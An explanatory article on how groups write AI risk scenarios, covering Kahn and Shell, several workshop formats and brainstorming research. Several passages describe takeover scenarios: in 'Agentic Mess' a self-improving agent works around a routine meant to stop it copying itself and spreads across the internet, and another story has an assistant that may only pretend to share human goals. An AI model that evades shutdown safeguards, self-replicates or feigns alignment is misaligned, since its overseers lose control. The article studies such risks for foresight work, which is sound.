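# Writing AI risk scenarios in groups: methods, evidence and uses

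## What is collaborative scenario writing, and why is it used for AI risk?

In collaborative scenario writing, a group writes short, concrete descriptions of how the future could unfold. Military and corporate planners developed the underlying method after the Second World War. Since the late 2010s, researchers, officials and sometimes members of the public have used it to think about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do great harm and how things could go well. The writers often work in a shared document. They produce many scenarios, read one another's, and then group, merge and select them.

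One such example comes from *60+ Possible Futures*, an online list of brief scenarios to which readers contributed. In it, people build many AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can handle roughly any intellectual task a person can). The AGIs have different goals and compete for resources, though they sometimes cooperate. They mostly ignore humanity, which is not a serious competitor. Eventually too few resources remain for people to live on, and humanity dies out.

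A forecast of the same event would include a probability and usually a date, such as a 1 per cent chance by 2060, but the example has neither. Petrini and Erkers, who wrote two reports on possible AI pathways, kept scenarios and forecasts apart. They designed each scenario to be plausible under specific conditions, then worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on separate questions about milestones in each future.

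A taxonomy entry names a type of outcome without explaining how it comes about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) has five categories. One is "unintentional omnicide", in which processes involving AI kill almost everyone although nobody intended to kill, and the example above would probably belong there. A science fiction story explains how events come about, but those events need not be plausible. Avin points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) that novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, feel pressure to give an AI a body such as a robot's, and are rarely held accountable for a misleading picture of the future.

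### Basic terms

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, without predicting that it will. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, add that it should trace back to current events, trends and policies. Hughes, in a review of the scholarly literature, notes that most typologies require a succession of events through time, so an isolated vision of the year 2050 would not qualify. A scenario example is a concrete, self-contained scenario, from one sentence to several pages long, that illustrates a type of risk. A vignette is a short future history told as a story. Foresight is the wider activity of organised thinking about several possible futures, whereas prediction tries to identify the one that will happen.

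A writing session usually has a divergent stage, in which people produce ideas, and a convergent stage, in which they group, merge and select them. Some groups now use a language model in one or both stages. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are computer programs that have learned to write from a very large body of text.

Coverage is the share of relevant possibilities that a set of scenarios represents. It matters because a scenario helps people think about the possibility it depicts, but not others. The American strategist Herman Kahn warned in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) that scenarios "may do little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out.

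Redundancy is the share of entries in a set that repeat the substance of another entry. What counts as a repeat is partly a matter of judgement. *60+ Possible Futures* promised to add any suggestion that did not substantially overlap with an existing item and that the compiler thought had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of happening. When a reader proposed an AI that discovers exotic physics and leaves humanity alone, the compiler replied that this was close enough to an entry about an AI that departs for a distant galaxy. The list now includes both entries and credits the reader.

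A scenario is plausible if it could happen, given what people know. Its probability is how likely it is to happen, and a long story can be plausible at every step but unlikely as a whole. Suppose a vignette has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. The online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that contains an extinction scenario, accordingly say that the story is not a prediction, while noting that each choice in it may seem plausible in isolation.

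### From nuclear war to AI

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to Kahn and colleagues in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. By laying out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, Kahn convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some far better than others. These scenarios resembled the synopsis of a play or film. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, and corporate planners came there to ask whether the method would work for business.

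The best-known of them worked at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Ted Newland was given no real indication of what his job there required, but he and a colleague, Henk Alkema, had sent senior executives the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. Around then Pierre Wack joined the effort and became its public face. Millett writes that Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric also changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events to an alternative end state, whatever steps led there. Writers on AI risk have mostly gone back to Kahn's sequences, since the steps are what sceptics dispute.

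Shell's planners were dissatisfied with forecasts. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports Wack's argument that forecasts usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's, so they fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) found the same dissatisfaction among corporate planners generally at the end of the 1960s, before the economic turbulence of the 1970s.

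Wack later claimed that scenarios from 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74, and advocates still cite this as the method's great success, but it is weak evidence that the method works. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, describes considerable hyperbole in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. It also argues that the scenarios were meant to persuade, presenting a bright future for oil to governments and the public when producer countries and environmentalists were talking about limits.

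Kahn and Wack both declined to attach probabilities to scenarios, and practitioners still disagree about whether to do so. According to Millett, their followers argue that numbers make a plausible story look like a prediction and seem more precise than anyone can be. They also argue that the least likely scenario may deserve the most attention, and that teams can usually agree on what is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, replies that teams and executives don't treat scenarios equally. They drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking, and having to state a probability forces them to explain their judgement.

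The case against assigning probabilities to whole scenarios is stronger for AI than it was for oil. Brundage notes in a doctoral dissertation on AI governance that AI experts give very different answers depending on whether a survey asks for the year by which a capability will reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year. If wording changes the estimates that much for a single milestone, a probability for a ten-step scenario means little. Scenario writers can still follow Petrini and Erkers and assign probabilities to particular milestones.

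Brundage also noted how little explicit scenario planning had been done on AI. That began to change in 2017. In February, some 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists met at Arizona State University and split into attackers and defenders to play out ways that AI could go badly wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *AI: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2017). The participants had contributed the scenarios themselves, according to *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Michael Wellman, a Michigan computer scientist, contributed one about stock-market manipulation. The same month, Brundage and Avin chaired a workshop of three dozen people on malicious uses of AI, and in June Brundage brought 11 people together in Oxford, where small groups sketched four futures in Google Docs. Another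 2017 workshop, on weaponised AI, led to the Army Cyber Institute's *The New Dogs of War*.

Groups then began writing scenarios for a wider audience. The research group AI Impacts held small workshops and collected the results in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ran a contest for hopeful but plausible futures with AGI, which drew about 150 entries according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding*. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which is closer to a prediction than most scenarios are. Academic use grew over the same years. Barnett and colleagues searched a major digital library of computing research and found 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. An average of two a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, then 11, 14 and 15 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the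 papers, 20 of which appeared in 2022 or later.

### Why write concrete examples?

The most common reason for writing AI risk scenarios is to explain how a catastrophe could happen. Hundreds of scientists and other public figures have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Critch and Tsimerman observe that many people respond by asking "But how?" A warning that doesn't answer this question is easy to dismiss. AI Impacts lists the shortage of plausible concrete scenarios among the general counterarguments to concern about AI risk. One good example is enough to rebut the claim that nobody can describe a path to catastrophe. It does much less to show that the path is likely, though a reader who finds the story convincing can easily think it does.

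Writing a scenario also tests whether an abstract view can be made concrete. Someone may believe that governments would stop a dangerous AI project in time without having pictured who would find out and what they would do next. Kahn thought analysts normally avoid such details because no particular set seems especially worth working through, even though a few arbitrarily chosen cases would help. AI Impacts wants people to test proposed safe outcomes this way, as well as extinction. Its announcement of a *Vignettes workshop* includes an example of the criticism writers should expect: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A writer who has no answer has found a gap, though it may be in the story rather than the view behind it. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* starts with the details instead, listing particular changes that might come before AGI so that people can check their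 general reasoning against them.

A third purpose, also on AI Impacts' list, is to notice themes that recur across stories and may deserve study. In four of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, for instance, machines make a state, a company or the machine economy itself self-sufficient, so it no longer needs other people. The same two people wrote all five stories, so the pattern may reflect their habits of thought. It would be better evidence if the same theme came from people who had not seen each other's work, which is a reason to count repeated ideas before deleting them.

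The last reason is to reduce bias by covering a wider range of possibilities. Kahn described "carry-over" thinking, the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present even when everyone knows it cannot. Thinking about AI often tends towards extremes instead, and Avin worries that utopias and dystopias draw attention away from the many possibilities between them. A varied set of scenarios should reduce both tendencies. Brundage tried to measure a similar effect at the Oxford workshop by asking participants before and after how confident they were in their expectations about AI. On a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 100 (full confidence), the average was almost unchanged, going from 58.75 to 58.59. With 11 participants, the survey could have detected only a very large effect, and one participant did report considering a wider variety of scenarios afterwards. A single scenario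 may even increase bias if readers fixate on it.

### Why a group?

One careful author could pursue all of these aims, but groups are useful mainly because the future of AI depends on computing, economics, politics and military affairs at once. Avin finds that experts who write from within one discipline make good arguments but have partial perspectives, and that their predictions tend to be poor. Barnett and colleagues also argue for including non-experts, because expert assessments have their own biases and a wider range of participants can make an imagined future more realistic.

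Participants may also benefit regardless of the quality of the text. Some scholars in Hughes's review value what people learn while building scenarios above the reliability of the scenarios. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on governing AI whose organisers found that stories with defined roles and detailed assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" debates. They present this as practical advice, not as a systematic evaluation.

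Bringing people together does not guarantee any of this. Avin lists groupthink and conservatism among the risks of interdisciplinary exercises. Brundage's Oxford group was mostly white, male and expert. It also spent so long choosing topics for its scenarios that it had little time left to write them.

A group therefore has to produce enough ideas, make them different from one another, and keep them credible. A handful of scenarios cannot cover much, but groups can produce many ideas. In the workshops behind *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), 45 AI practitioners came up with 244 distinct risks. Variety is harder to get, because people with similar training who talk to each other may well write the same story in different words. To keep scenarios credible, AI Impacts' method is to have others comment on a draft's realism and to revise until the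 objections subside. That kind of review can reduce variety, because the strangest drafts attract the most objections. Kahn called plausibility "a great virtue" in a scenario, but still told writers not to confine themselves to the most plausible or conventional cases, arguing that history often produces events that most observers would have dismissed beforehand.

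## How does a scenario-writing workshop run?

In most workshops, people write, read one another's drafts, discuss them and revise. Organisers differ more in how they choose the futures to write about. In 2021 AI Impacts let each writer choose. Later, a team at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers work on research projects, mapped possible paths to catastrophe and picked two to write up. In early 2024 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, and several colleagues asked participants to write about the future they thought most likely.

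### AI Impacts' vignette workshops

Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised an online workshop for AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June 2021, after a trial day some months earlier. It was scheduled from 10am until about 4pm California time on both days. In the announcement, *Vignettes workshop*, they suggested that people come on the Friday if they counted it as work and on the Saturday if they counted it as play. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, because the aim was to write down what they had and then improve it. Anyone who didn't want to write could come just to criticise.

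Each writer drafts a plausible history of the coming years, and the others pick out the parts they don't believe. In one of the organisers' examples, a story has twenty nations promise one another not to build "agent AI", meaning AI that pursues goals by acting on its own, and a critic asks why and how they would do this. The writer might answer by adding an accident that frightened the governments, or a way for them to check on each other. The critics then read the new version, and the process repeats until they have no serious objections left to its realism.

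That stopping rule depends heavily on who the critics are, because they may stop objecting either when the story has improved or when those who remain share the writer's assumptions. The rule also doesn't correct bias in the collection as a whole. If ten people all write about a race between the United States and China, criticism will improve their stories but won't add other scenarios. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios". By October 2021 it had run two small workshops.

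The open brief also led to very different kinds of text. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said his memory of the event was rusty, but he recalled that some people wrote timelines with dates, while others invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. A day in the life can show what a future would feel like, but it leaves out how the world got there, which is the part critics most need to examine. Kokotajlo's own draft was a timeline. After about two months of half-time work, it apparently grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario published later in 2021.

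### The scenario forecasting workshop

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave participants much firmer instructions in 2024. Romeo Dean, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reprinted the prompt in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025). Participants had two hours to write alone about the path from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The organisers defined ASI as AI that matches or beats the best humans at almost every cognitive task and far exceeds them at most of the important ones.

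Writers first chose the year by which they thought ASI was 50 per cent likely, or the single most likely year, and imagined that it arrived then. They then told the story in five chronological stages. Stage 1 started in the present, and stage 5 either described the arrival of ASI or explained why nobody would have built it by 2074. The stages could cover any length of time, so a writer who expected a sudden acceleration could put the last three in the same year. The organisers asked for events that bear on when ASI arrives, whether humanity loses control and whether the outcome is good. Writers could include self-driving cars and AI-generated films, but readers would want to know about the automation of AI research and the behaviour of governments.

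The prompt also included a test that writers could apply to their own drafts. The writer imagines a critic who complains that reality will never turn out like this because the story makes too many unjustified assumptions. The writer agrees, then asks whether any change other than removing content would make the story more plausible. If the critic can't think of one, the draft is good enough. The test excludes cuts because they would make any story more probable, so a draft is compared only with equally specific alternatives.

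In the second session, participants reviewed their drafts in groups of three. To guide the discussion, the organisers asked readers to suppose that the writer's scenario had come true up to a given stage, and then to say by what year ASI would then seem 50 per cent likely. They asked similar questions about the chances of humanity losing control and of a good future.

In a made-up example, a writer's scenario reaches ASI in 2030, but a reader in the group expects it in 2045. The reader still answers 2045 when asked to suppose that stages 1 and 2 have happened, but answers 2031 when asked to suppose that stage 3, in which AI systems take over most AI research, has happened too. The two therefore agree about what automated research would lead to, but disagree about whether it will come so soon. If the reader had still answered 2045 after supposing stage 3, the disagreement would have been about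 the effects of automation. An ordinary discussion could easily confuse these two disagreements.

The third session was for free discussion and revision within the groups, followed by brief feedback. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled out the survey thought the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers wondered whether it would be better to spend more of the workshop writing. Lifland thought the event had mostly made people do something they already wanted to do. The survey measured what people valued, which may not be what improved their scenarios. Experiments that compare working alone with working together are better evidence of what improves scenarios, and the next section covers them.

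Dean and a fellow organiser then adapted the format for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers dropped the conditional probability questions, which are the most distinctive part of Lifland's format and have been tried only once, and thought the session was better without them. They added forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, which was too many for the time available, and in hindsight they would have kept about three.

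By late 2024 the team had shortened the exercise to fit a 90-minute session at The Curve, an AI conference. The template they handed out, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, has two stages instead of five. Participants spent 35 minutes on the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes on what came after. The organisers listed questions under each heading, including which actor gets there first, how far behind the others are, whether anyone steals the technology and how things end for people on Earth. They told participants to write their best guess rather than try to entertain anyone or prove a point.

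When participants write their best guesses, a future that they all consider 5 per cent likely will appear in nobody's scenario, however bad it would be. People who follow the same news and experts may also have similar best guesses, although they can still disagree widely about how fast events will unfold. After a later session, Kokotajlo's team taped the printed scenarios to a wall in order, from the fastest timelines to the slowest, so that people could compare them.

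### The AI Safety Camp failure stories

The AI Safety Camp team, led by Karl von Wendt, set out in 2023 to write specific stories about uncontrollable AI. It spent the first part of the project identifying the range of possible scenarios. Members reviewed earlier stories and attempts to classify AI risk, and listed criteria by which scenarios differ. They put some of these criteria into a table of example scenarios and then published a map of the possibilities.

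In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues started from four assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced AI will be able to get round any human attempt to correct or stop it. The second is that it needs only certain skills to do this, such as hacking or manipulation, and doesn't have to be an AGI. The third is that people will develop such an AI before they know how to give an AI provably beneficial goals. The fourth is that an uncontrollable AI will, with significant probability, cause an existential catastrophe. The team followed each path only until humans lost control, since what happens afterwards depends on the AI's goal.

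The map is organised around two distinctions. The first is whether an AI acts autonomously or as part of a "man-machine system", such as a company whose staff use AI to maximise profits. The second is whether one system dominates or many compete.

| | Many competing systems | One dominant system |
|---|---|---|
| **People and AI acting together** | The world of 2023, with no immediate existential risk | A company or state uses AI to control the world, and its values become permanent |
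| **AI acting autonomously** | Many AIs take over more and more until society breaks down | A single misaligned AI decides the future and probably destroys humanity |

The team believed the first three situations were unstable and would eventually lead to the fourth. If rival AIs improve at different speeds, the leading AI soon has nothing to gain from cooperating with the rest. If people control the dominant system, they come to rely on its decisions and end up as figureheads. The team called this "takeover from within".

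A more detailed flow chart traced the routes. The upper half showed paths on which people stay more or less in charge, at least at first, and the lower half showed paths with autonomous AI. The team also noticed a kind of catastrophe that didn't require losing control of an AI. In one example, an AI-controlled hacking attack accidentally destroys most of the infrastructure connected to the internet. This was outside the project's subject, and a team that had started by writing a story about uncontrollable AI might never have thought of it.

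The map's routes vary more than its endings. The team's assumptions leave no obvious place for a future in which people keep control of advanced AI, and the belief that three of the four situations collapse into the fourth narrows the endings further. A group that also wanted hopeful scenarios, or disasters short of extinction, would need to relax those assumptions before drawing its own map.

The team then wrote two stories. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) follows the lower half of the map. A group of open-source developers builds an AI agent that can improve itself, with a routine to stop it from making copies. The agent treats the routine as a bug and works around it. Its copies spread across the internet, the ones that are hardest to detect survive countermeasures, and the strongest eventually controls most technical infrastructure. The second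 story follows takeover from within. A company releases a popular personal assistant over the objections of its safety team, although nobody can tell whether it shares human goals or is only pretending to, and the managers later find that they have become figureheads.

Commenting on the first story, Kokotajlo said that the best AGIs would always be in the large laboratories, though he didn't find the plot completely implausible. Von Wendt agreed. The Camp team had picked the plot because few people had described such a scenario in detail, and to show that open-source development could be dangerous too. Lifland's participants would have had to leave it out, since it wasn't anyone's best guess. The Camp team's reason for choosing it was a good one for a collection meant to cover many possibilities.

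### What the shared document does

Organisers usually prepare a template so that people answer the same questions and readers can compare the results. They have to judge how much to specify. At a hackathon, Apart Research's *General Notes, Ideas, and Thoughts* did little more than invite participants to write a story about a future with AI and how it came about. The future could be good, bad or somewhere in between, and the story could perhaps look back from 2040. Too little prompting can leave people vague. One organiser of a July 2025 workshop wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that the speakers should have been prompted for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

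A larger event needs more guidance. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* describes a Zoom session on positive AI futures for about 90 people, held for the World Economic Forum and a Berkeley AI research centre. Each small group had its own Google Slides deck with instructions, a completed example and blank slides to fill in. The example helps people who missed the explanation, but it also gives every group the same idea to copy. An organiser who wants variety could use an example on an unrelated subject.

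Drafting can be private or visible to others. At The Curve, each participant had a separate file in a folder that the organisers had already shared with everyone, and could take the file out if they preferred. Participants could read each other's unfinished drafts, though they had little reason to. Organisers who want independent ideas can wait until the writing period is over to share the folder.

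When a group writes together, one person usually types. Stanford's *Futures Activity Instructions*, for a session on shared slides, assign one member as scribe and another to keep time and follow the instructions. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, part of a government foresight manual, recommends a computer and a large screen in every breakout room so that the group can work in real time. When everyone can see the screen, people can correct the scribe's version of their ideas and notice if the scribe leaves out something that seemed odd or hard to summarise.

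Margin comments tie an objection to a particular sentence. Several people can comment at once, so the most talkative person in the room has less influence, and the writer still decides what to change. The method also works for far more critics than could take part in a discussion. In the biggest round of feedback on *AI 2027*, in December 2024, more than 100 people commented on the draft.

Programs such as Google Docs automatically keep a version history, so writers can restore a passage that was better before they revised it in response to criticism. Organisers can also compare first and final drafts to see whether review made the stories more alike, which is hard to judge from the final drafts alone.

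The same record can undermine anonymity, since it normally shows which account made each edit. People who work at AI companies or in government may need to stay anonymous to write frankly. At The Curve, names were optional, and participants had to remove the words "no print" from the file name if they were happy for the organisers to print their scenarios for others to read. Three of the six people who published scenarios from Lifland's workshop did so anonymously. If anonymity matters, the organiser should collect the text through a form or paste it into a new file.

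Facilitators are most useful when they notice that people are stuck. At the Zoom workshop, the organisers flipped through the groups' slides during each exercise and sent someone to help any group that seemed confused, without interrupting the others. Facilitators can also relieve pressure to agree. In the opening exercise of Goethe-Institut's *How AI shapes our future*, they give people five minutes to imagine together how AI became an inevitable part of life, and the group doesn't need to settle on one scenario.

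Expert facilitators can end up shaping the content. At a 2026 workshop held by SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin, three science fiction specialists each coached a group of five, and each group had to write a dystopian, utopian or ambivalent future for the next ten years. The coaches then drew on the sessions to write their own short stories, which SCRIPTS (2026) published. These are probably better than what a group could write in an hour, but they are weaker evidence of what the participants thought.

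### Criticising a scenario for plausibility

Critics most often object that a story skips a step. Kokotajlo gave Sun two examples from a scenario contest held after *AI 2027*. In one entry, everything stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global governance. Kokotajlo thought either might happen but marked both down. Both entries seem to lack an explanation of how the first situation led to the second.

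*Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette*, a scenario from The Curve, shows how a writer might respond to objections. In it, Anthropic creates AGI in 2027, but ASI doesn't arrive until about 2037. That ten-year gap drew the most objections. Several readers could not see what would hold back further progress once AI had reached human level and everyone was racing. Kasten explained that he had added the date as time was running out, partly to provoke debate, and sketched an argument in which the leading powers spend much of their capacity on stopping others from catching up. One reader replied that working this out properly would either change Kasten's mind or produce an interesting new argument.

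Kasten considered changing the date to "203X" before publishing so that it wouldn't dominate the discussion, but kept the date from the workshop draft. A vaguer date would have quietened the critics without making the story more plausible. Moving ASI to 2028 would have satisfied them, but it would also have made the scenario much more like everyone else's. Adding the missing explanation takes longer, but it is the only one of these revisions that keeps an unusual idea and improves it.

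Revision can't settle objections to an assumption on which the whole story rests. Von Wendt and colleagues listed such assumptions at the end of *Agentic Mess*. One was that open-source agents would become a major movement. They wrote that the events in the story would be implausible if the early agents disappointed their users and interest faded. A reader can accept or reject that condition without dismissing the rest of the story. The team also made small repairs, such as adding a few lines of dialogue to the second story after a comment from Kokotajlo.

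Hopeful scenarios need criticism at least as much. Hermann, who coached the utopian group at the Berlin workshop, writes in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (2026) that positive futures in earlier workshops tended to be clichés or to rest on unrealistic assumptions about human nature, such as that well-informed people automatically make the right decisions. Her group made its vision more concrete by following a teenager called Kai through an ordinary day. This showed what life would be like, but the group had only an hour and little time to explain how society would get there.

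The Zoom workshop's organisers built difficulties into the exercises. Groups designed a "dashboard" of things their society should optimise, then passed it to another group, which looked for ways it could go wrong. They also told the story of their future in four newspaper headlines: a major obstacle, a development that might overcome it, a setback caused by resistance, and evidence that the obstacle was gone. Later the organisers announced that an earthquake had struck, and the groups had to work out how their new institutions would cope. Another online workshop, *Creating and exploring AGI scenarios*, fixed the start and end of some stories. Some go from a hopeful situation to disaster and others from a confused situation to successful governance, so the writers have to concentrate on the steps in between.

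### What evidence is there that it works?

Nearly all the evidence that these workshops succeed comes from participants who said they enjoyed them or found them useful, and the organisers are usually the ones who publish it. The 23 survey responses from Lifland's workshop are the most systematic example. Techdirt called the feedback on the Zoom event "astounding" but gave no figures. Hermann reports that one participant was deeply moved and had never before thought so positively about the future. None of these organisers compared the scenarios with what similar people would have written without a workshop, so there is no way to tell whether the format made the scenarios more varied or more credible.

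Some writers have described specific things they learned, which is more informative than general satisfaction. Dean spent three Sundays in 2025 on a longer version of the exercise, part of which covered how soon China could make its own advanced chip-making machines. Dean had treated the dates as a median guess, but after finishing that part and talking to experts put them at about the 30th percentile, which means a 70 per cent chance that it will take longer. Kokotajlo said that going year by year in 2021 had raised the question of how companies would react when users asked chatbots about their feelings. These are good examples of what writing a scenario can do, but they are weaker evidence about workshops, since both writers seem to have made their discoveries while working through the details alone.

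A workshop may be useful mainly because it gets people to write. The contest that followed *AI 2027* drew only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were very poor. Lifland's workshop gave people protected time and company, and participants who had been meaning to write a scenario produced drafts. The two groups were probably very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A few observers point to the accuracy of *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* credits it with predicting many important developments, including the rise of chatbots and of models that reason in writing before they answer. Kokotajlo says he also got a number of things wrong. More importantly, people single out this scenario because it did well. Judging the 2021 workshops by accuracy would require scoring every vignette they produced, and many were never meant as forecasts.

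### A half-day agenda for 12 people

Nobody has tested the illustrative agenda below in this form. It combines the silent writing and groups of three from Lifland's workshop, the cycle of criticism and revision from AI Impacts, and the map from AI Safety Camp. It lasts four hours and needs one facilitator besides the 12 writers.

| Time | Activity | Prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Explain the task, the definition of AGI and the rules on sharing | "Open your file. Add your name only if you want to." | 12 private files made from one template |
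| 0:15–1:25 | Write alone, in silence | "Describe the most likely path you can from today to the first AGI, and the five years after it. Use three dated stages. Start the last one by 1:00." | 12 drafts of one or two pages |
| 1:25–1:35 | Break | | The facilitator opens the folder |
| 1:35–2:15 | Review in four groups of three, 13 minutes per draft: 5 to read and comment, 8 to talk | "If the world followed this story through stage 2, when would you expect AGI? Which step needs another event before it?" | At least two margin comments from each reader, or 48 in all |
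| 2:15–2:35 | Revise alone | "Answer each objection with a missing cause, a different event or a stated assumption." | 12 revised drafts, each with a list of assumptions |
| 2:35–2:45 | Break | | |
| 2:45–3:05 | Map the scenarios together | "Sum up your story in one sentence. Do people or AI systems make the key decisions? Does one actor dominate, or do many compete? Does it end well or badly?" | 12 notes on a grid, with the empty regions marked |
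| 3:05–3:30 | Write alone again | "Write one paragraph for an empty region. It has to be possible, but it needn't be likely." | 12 short scenarios |
| 3:30–3:45 | Discuss as a group | "Which scenario surprised you? Which felt most comfortable, and why?" | Notes on disagreements and recurring themes |
| 3:45–4:00 | Fill in a feedback form | "Name one thing you now think is more or less likely. May we publish your text?" | 12 forms and a record of permissions |

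The last stage has a deadline for starting because endings suffer when time runs out. Kasten's most disputed date was added at the last minute, and Dean thought the endings were the weakest part of a scenario that had taken three days. The questions for the final discussion are adapted from the UK government's facilitation worksheet *Scenarios*, in which facilitators ask what surprised people and which future they find most comfortable or most challenging.

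In the first writing period, each person writes their best guess, and these will probably cluster in a few parts of the grid. The grid has eight regions, one for each pairing of four combinations of actors with two kinds of ending. In the second period, people write scenarios for the empty regions. A group that cares only about catastrophes can drop the question about endings and split the grid by type of harm instead.

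If everyone finishes, the workshop produces 24 scenario examples, half of them a page or more and half a single paragraph. None will be close to a finished publication, given that *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year. Some will repeat each other, and the organisers should keep these, along with the first drafts, until someone has counted and merged the repeats.

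## Do people produce better ideas alone or together?

Four people who think separately and then pool their ideas usually end up with about twice as many as four people who talk together. Most of the difference seems to come from having to wait for a turn to speak. A shared document removes the wait because everyone can type at once, but it also lets people read each other's entries. This can prompt new ideas or keep everyone on the same few subjects, so organisers have to decide when to make entries visible.

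### Osborn's claim and how psychologists tested it

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, made brainstorming popular in the 1950s with the book *Applied Imagination*. Osborn told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve each other's suggestions, and withhold criticism. Osborn claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group that followed these rules as when working alone.

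Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim in 1958 by giving people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. To make the comparison fair, they pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone and counted any repeated idea once. Psychologists call four such people a nominal group. If they write 10 ideas each and 12 of the 40 repeat something already on the list, the nominal group scores 28. Nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, the opposite of what Osborn had predicted.

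Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) found the same overall pattern. Miller (2009) describes a classroom exercise in which nominal groups reliably do better, with data from 105 student groups in 12 classes. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, still estimated that a talking group of four produces about half as much as four people working alone.

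The early evidence on quality was less clear. Six of the studies Diehl and Stroebe listed added up the quality ratings of all a group's ideas. Nominal groups scored higher every time, but a group with more ideas can get a higher total even if those ideas are mediocre. Studies that measured average quality or counted only the good ideas had conflicting results.

### Why talking groups fall behind

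Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know what causes the loss. People in a group might free ride, leaving the work to others because nobody will know who contributed what. They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of being judged, despite the rule against criticism. Or the cause might be production blocking, where only one person can speak at a time and the rest have to wait.

To test for free riding, the researchers asked 48 German schoolboys to spend 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". They told some boys that they would assess each person's output separately and told others that they would pool the group's output. Groups that talked averaged 32 ideas when members expected individual assessment and 24 when they didn't. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 84 and 65. Expecting individual assessment therefore increased output,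 but groups that talked and expected it still had only half as many ideas as nominal groups that didn't. Nominal groups also had more good ideas, about 13 with individual assessment and 6 without, compared with 3 and 2 for groups that talked. Average originality and feasibility were much the same in all four conditions, so working alone had produced more ideas of every quality.

The second experiment tested the effect of fear of judgement. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone. Some were told that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, and others that psychology classes would watch a recording. When asked how to improve life in the suburbs, students with no audience averaged 63 ideas, those who expected a class to watch averaged 37, and those who expected judges averaged 31. Diehl and Stroebe had predicted a drop only on controversial topics, but it was just as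 clear on uncontroversial ones like this.

Fear of judgement can therefore silence people, but it may not be why groups do badly. If group members already fear each other's judgement, adding outside judges should affect them less than it affects people working alone. The third experiment, with 64 students, found no statistically significant difference of this kind, but it had only two groups in each condition and could easily have missed one. The threat of judgement mattered mainly when people expected individual assessment, where it cut the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66. When people expected the researchers to pool their ideas, output fell only from 82 to 78.

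The fourth experiment tested production blocking by imposing it on people who were alone. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of four lights, one for each member of their group. Each light came on when that member spoke. In two of the conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Could they hear each other? | Did they have to wait? | Average number of ideas |
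|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | No | Yes | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.67 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106.00 |

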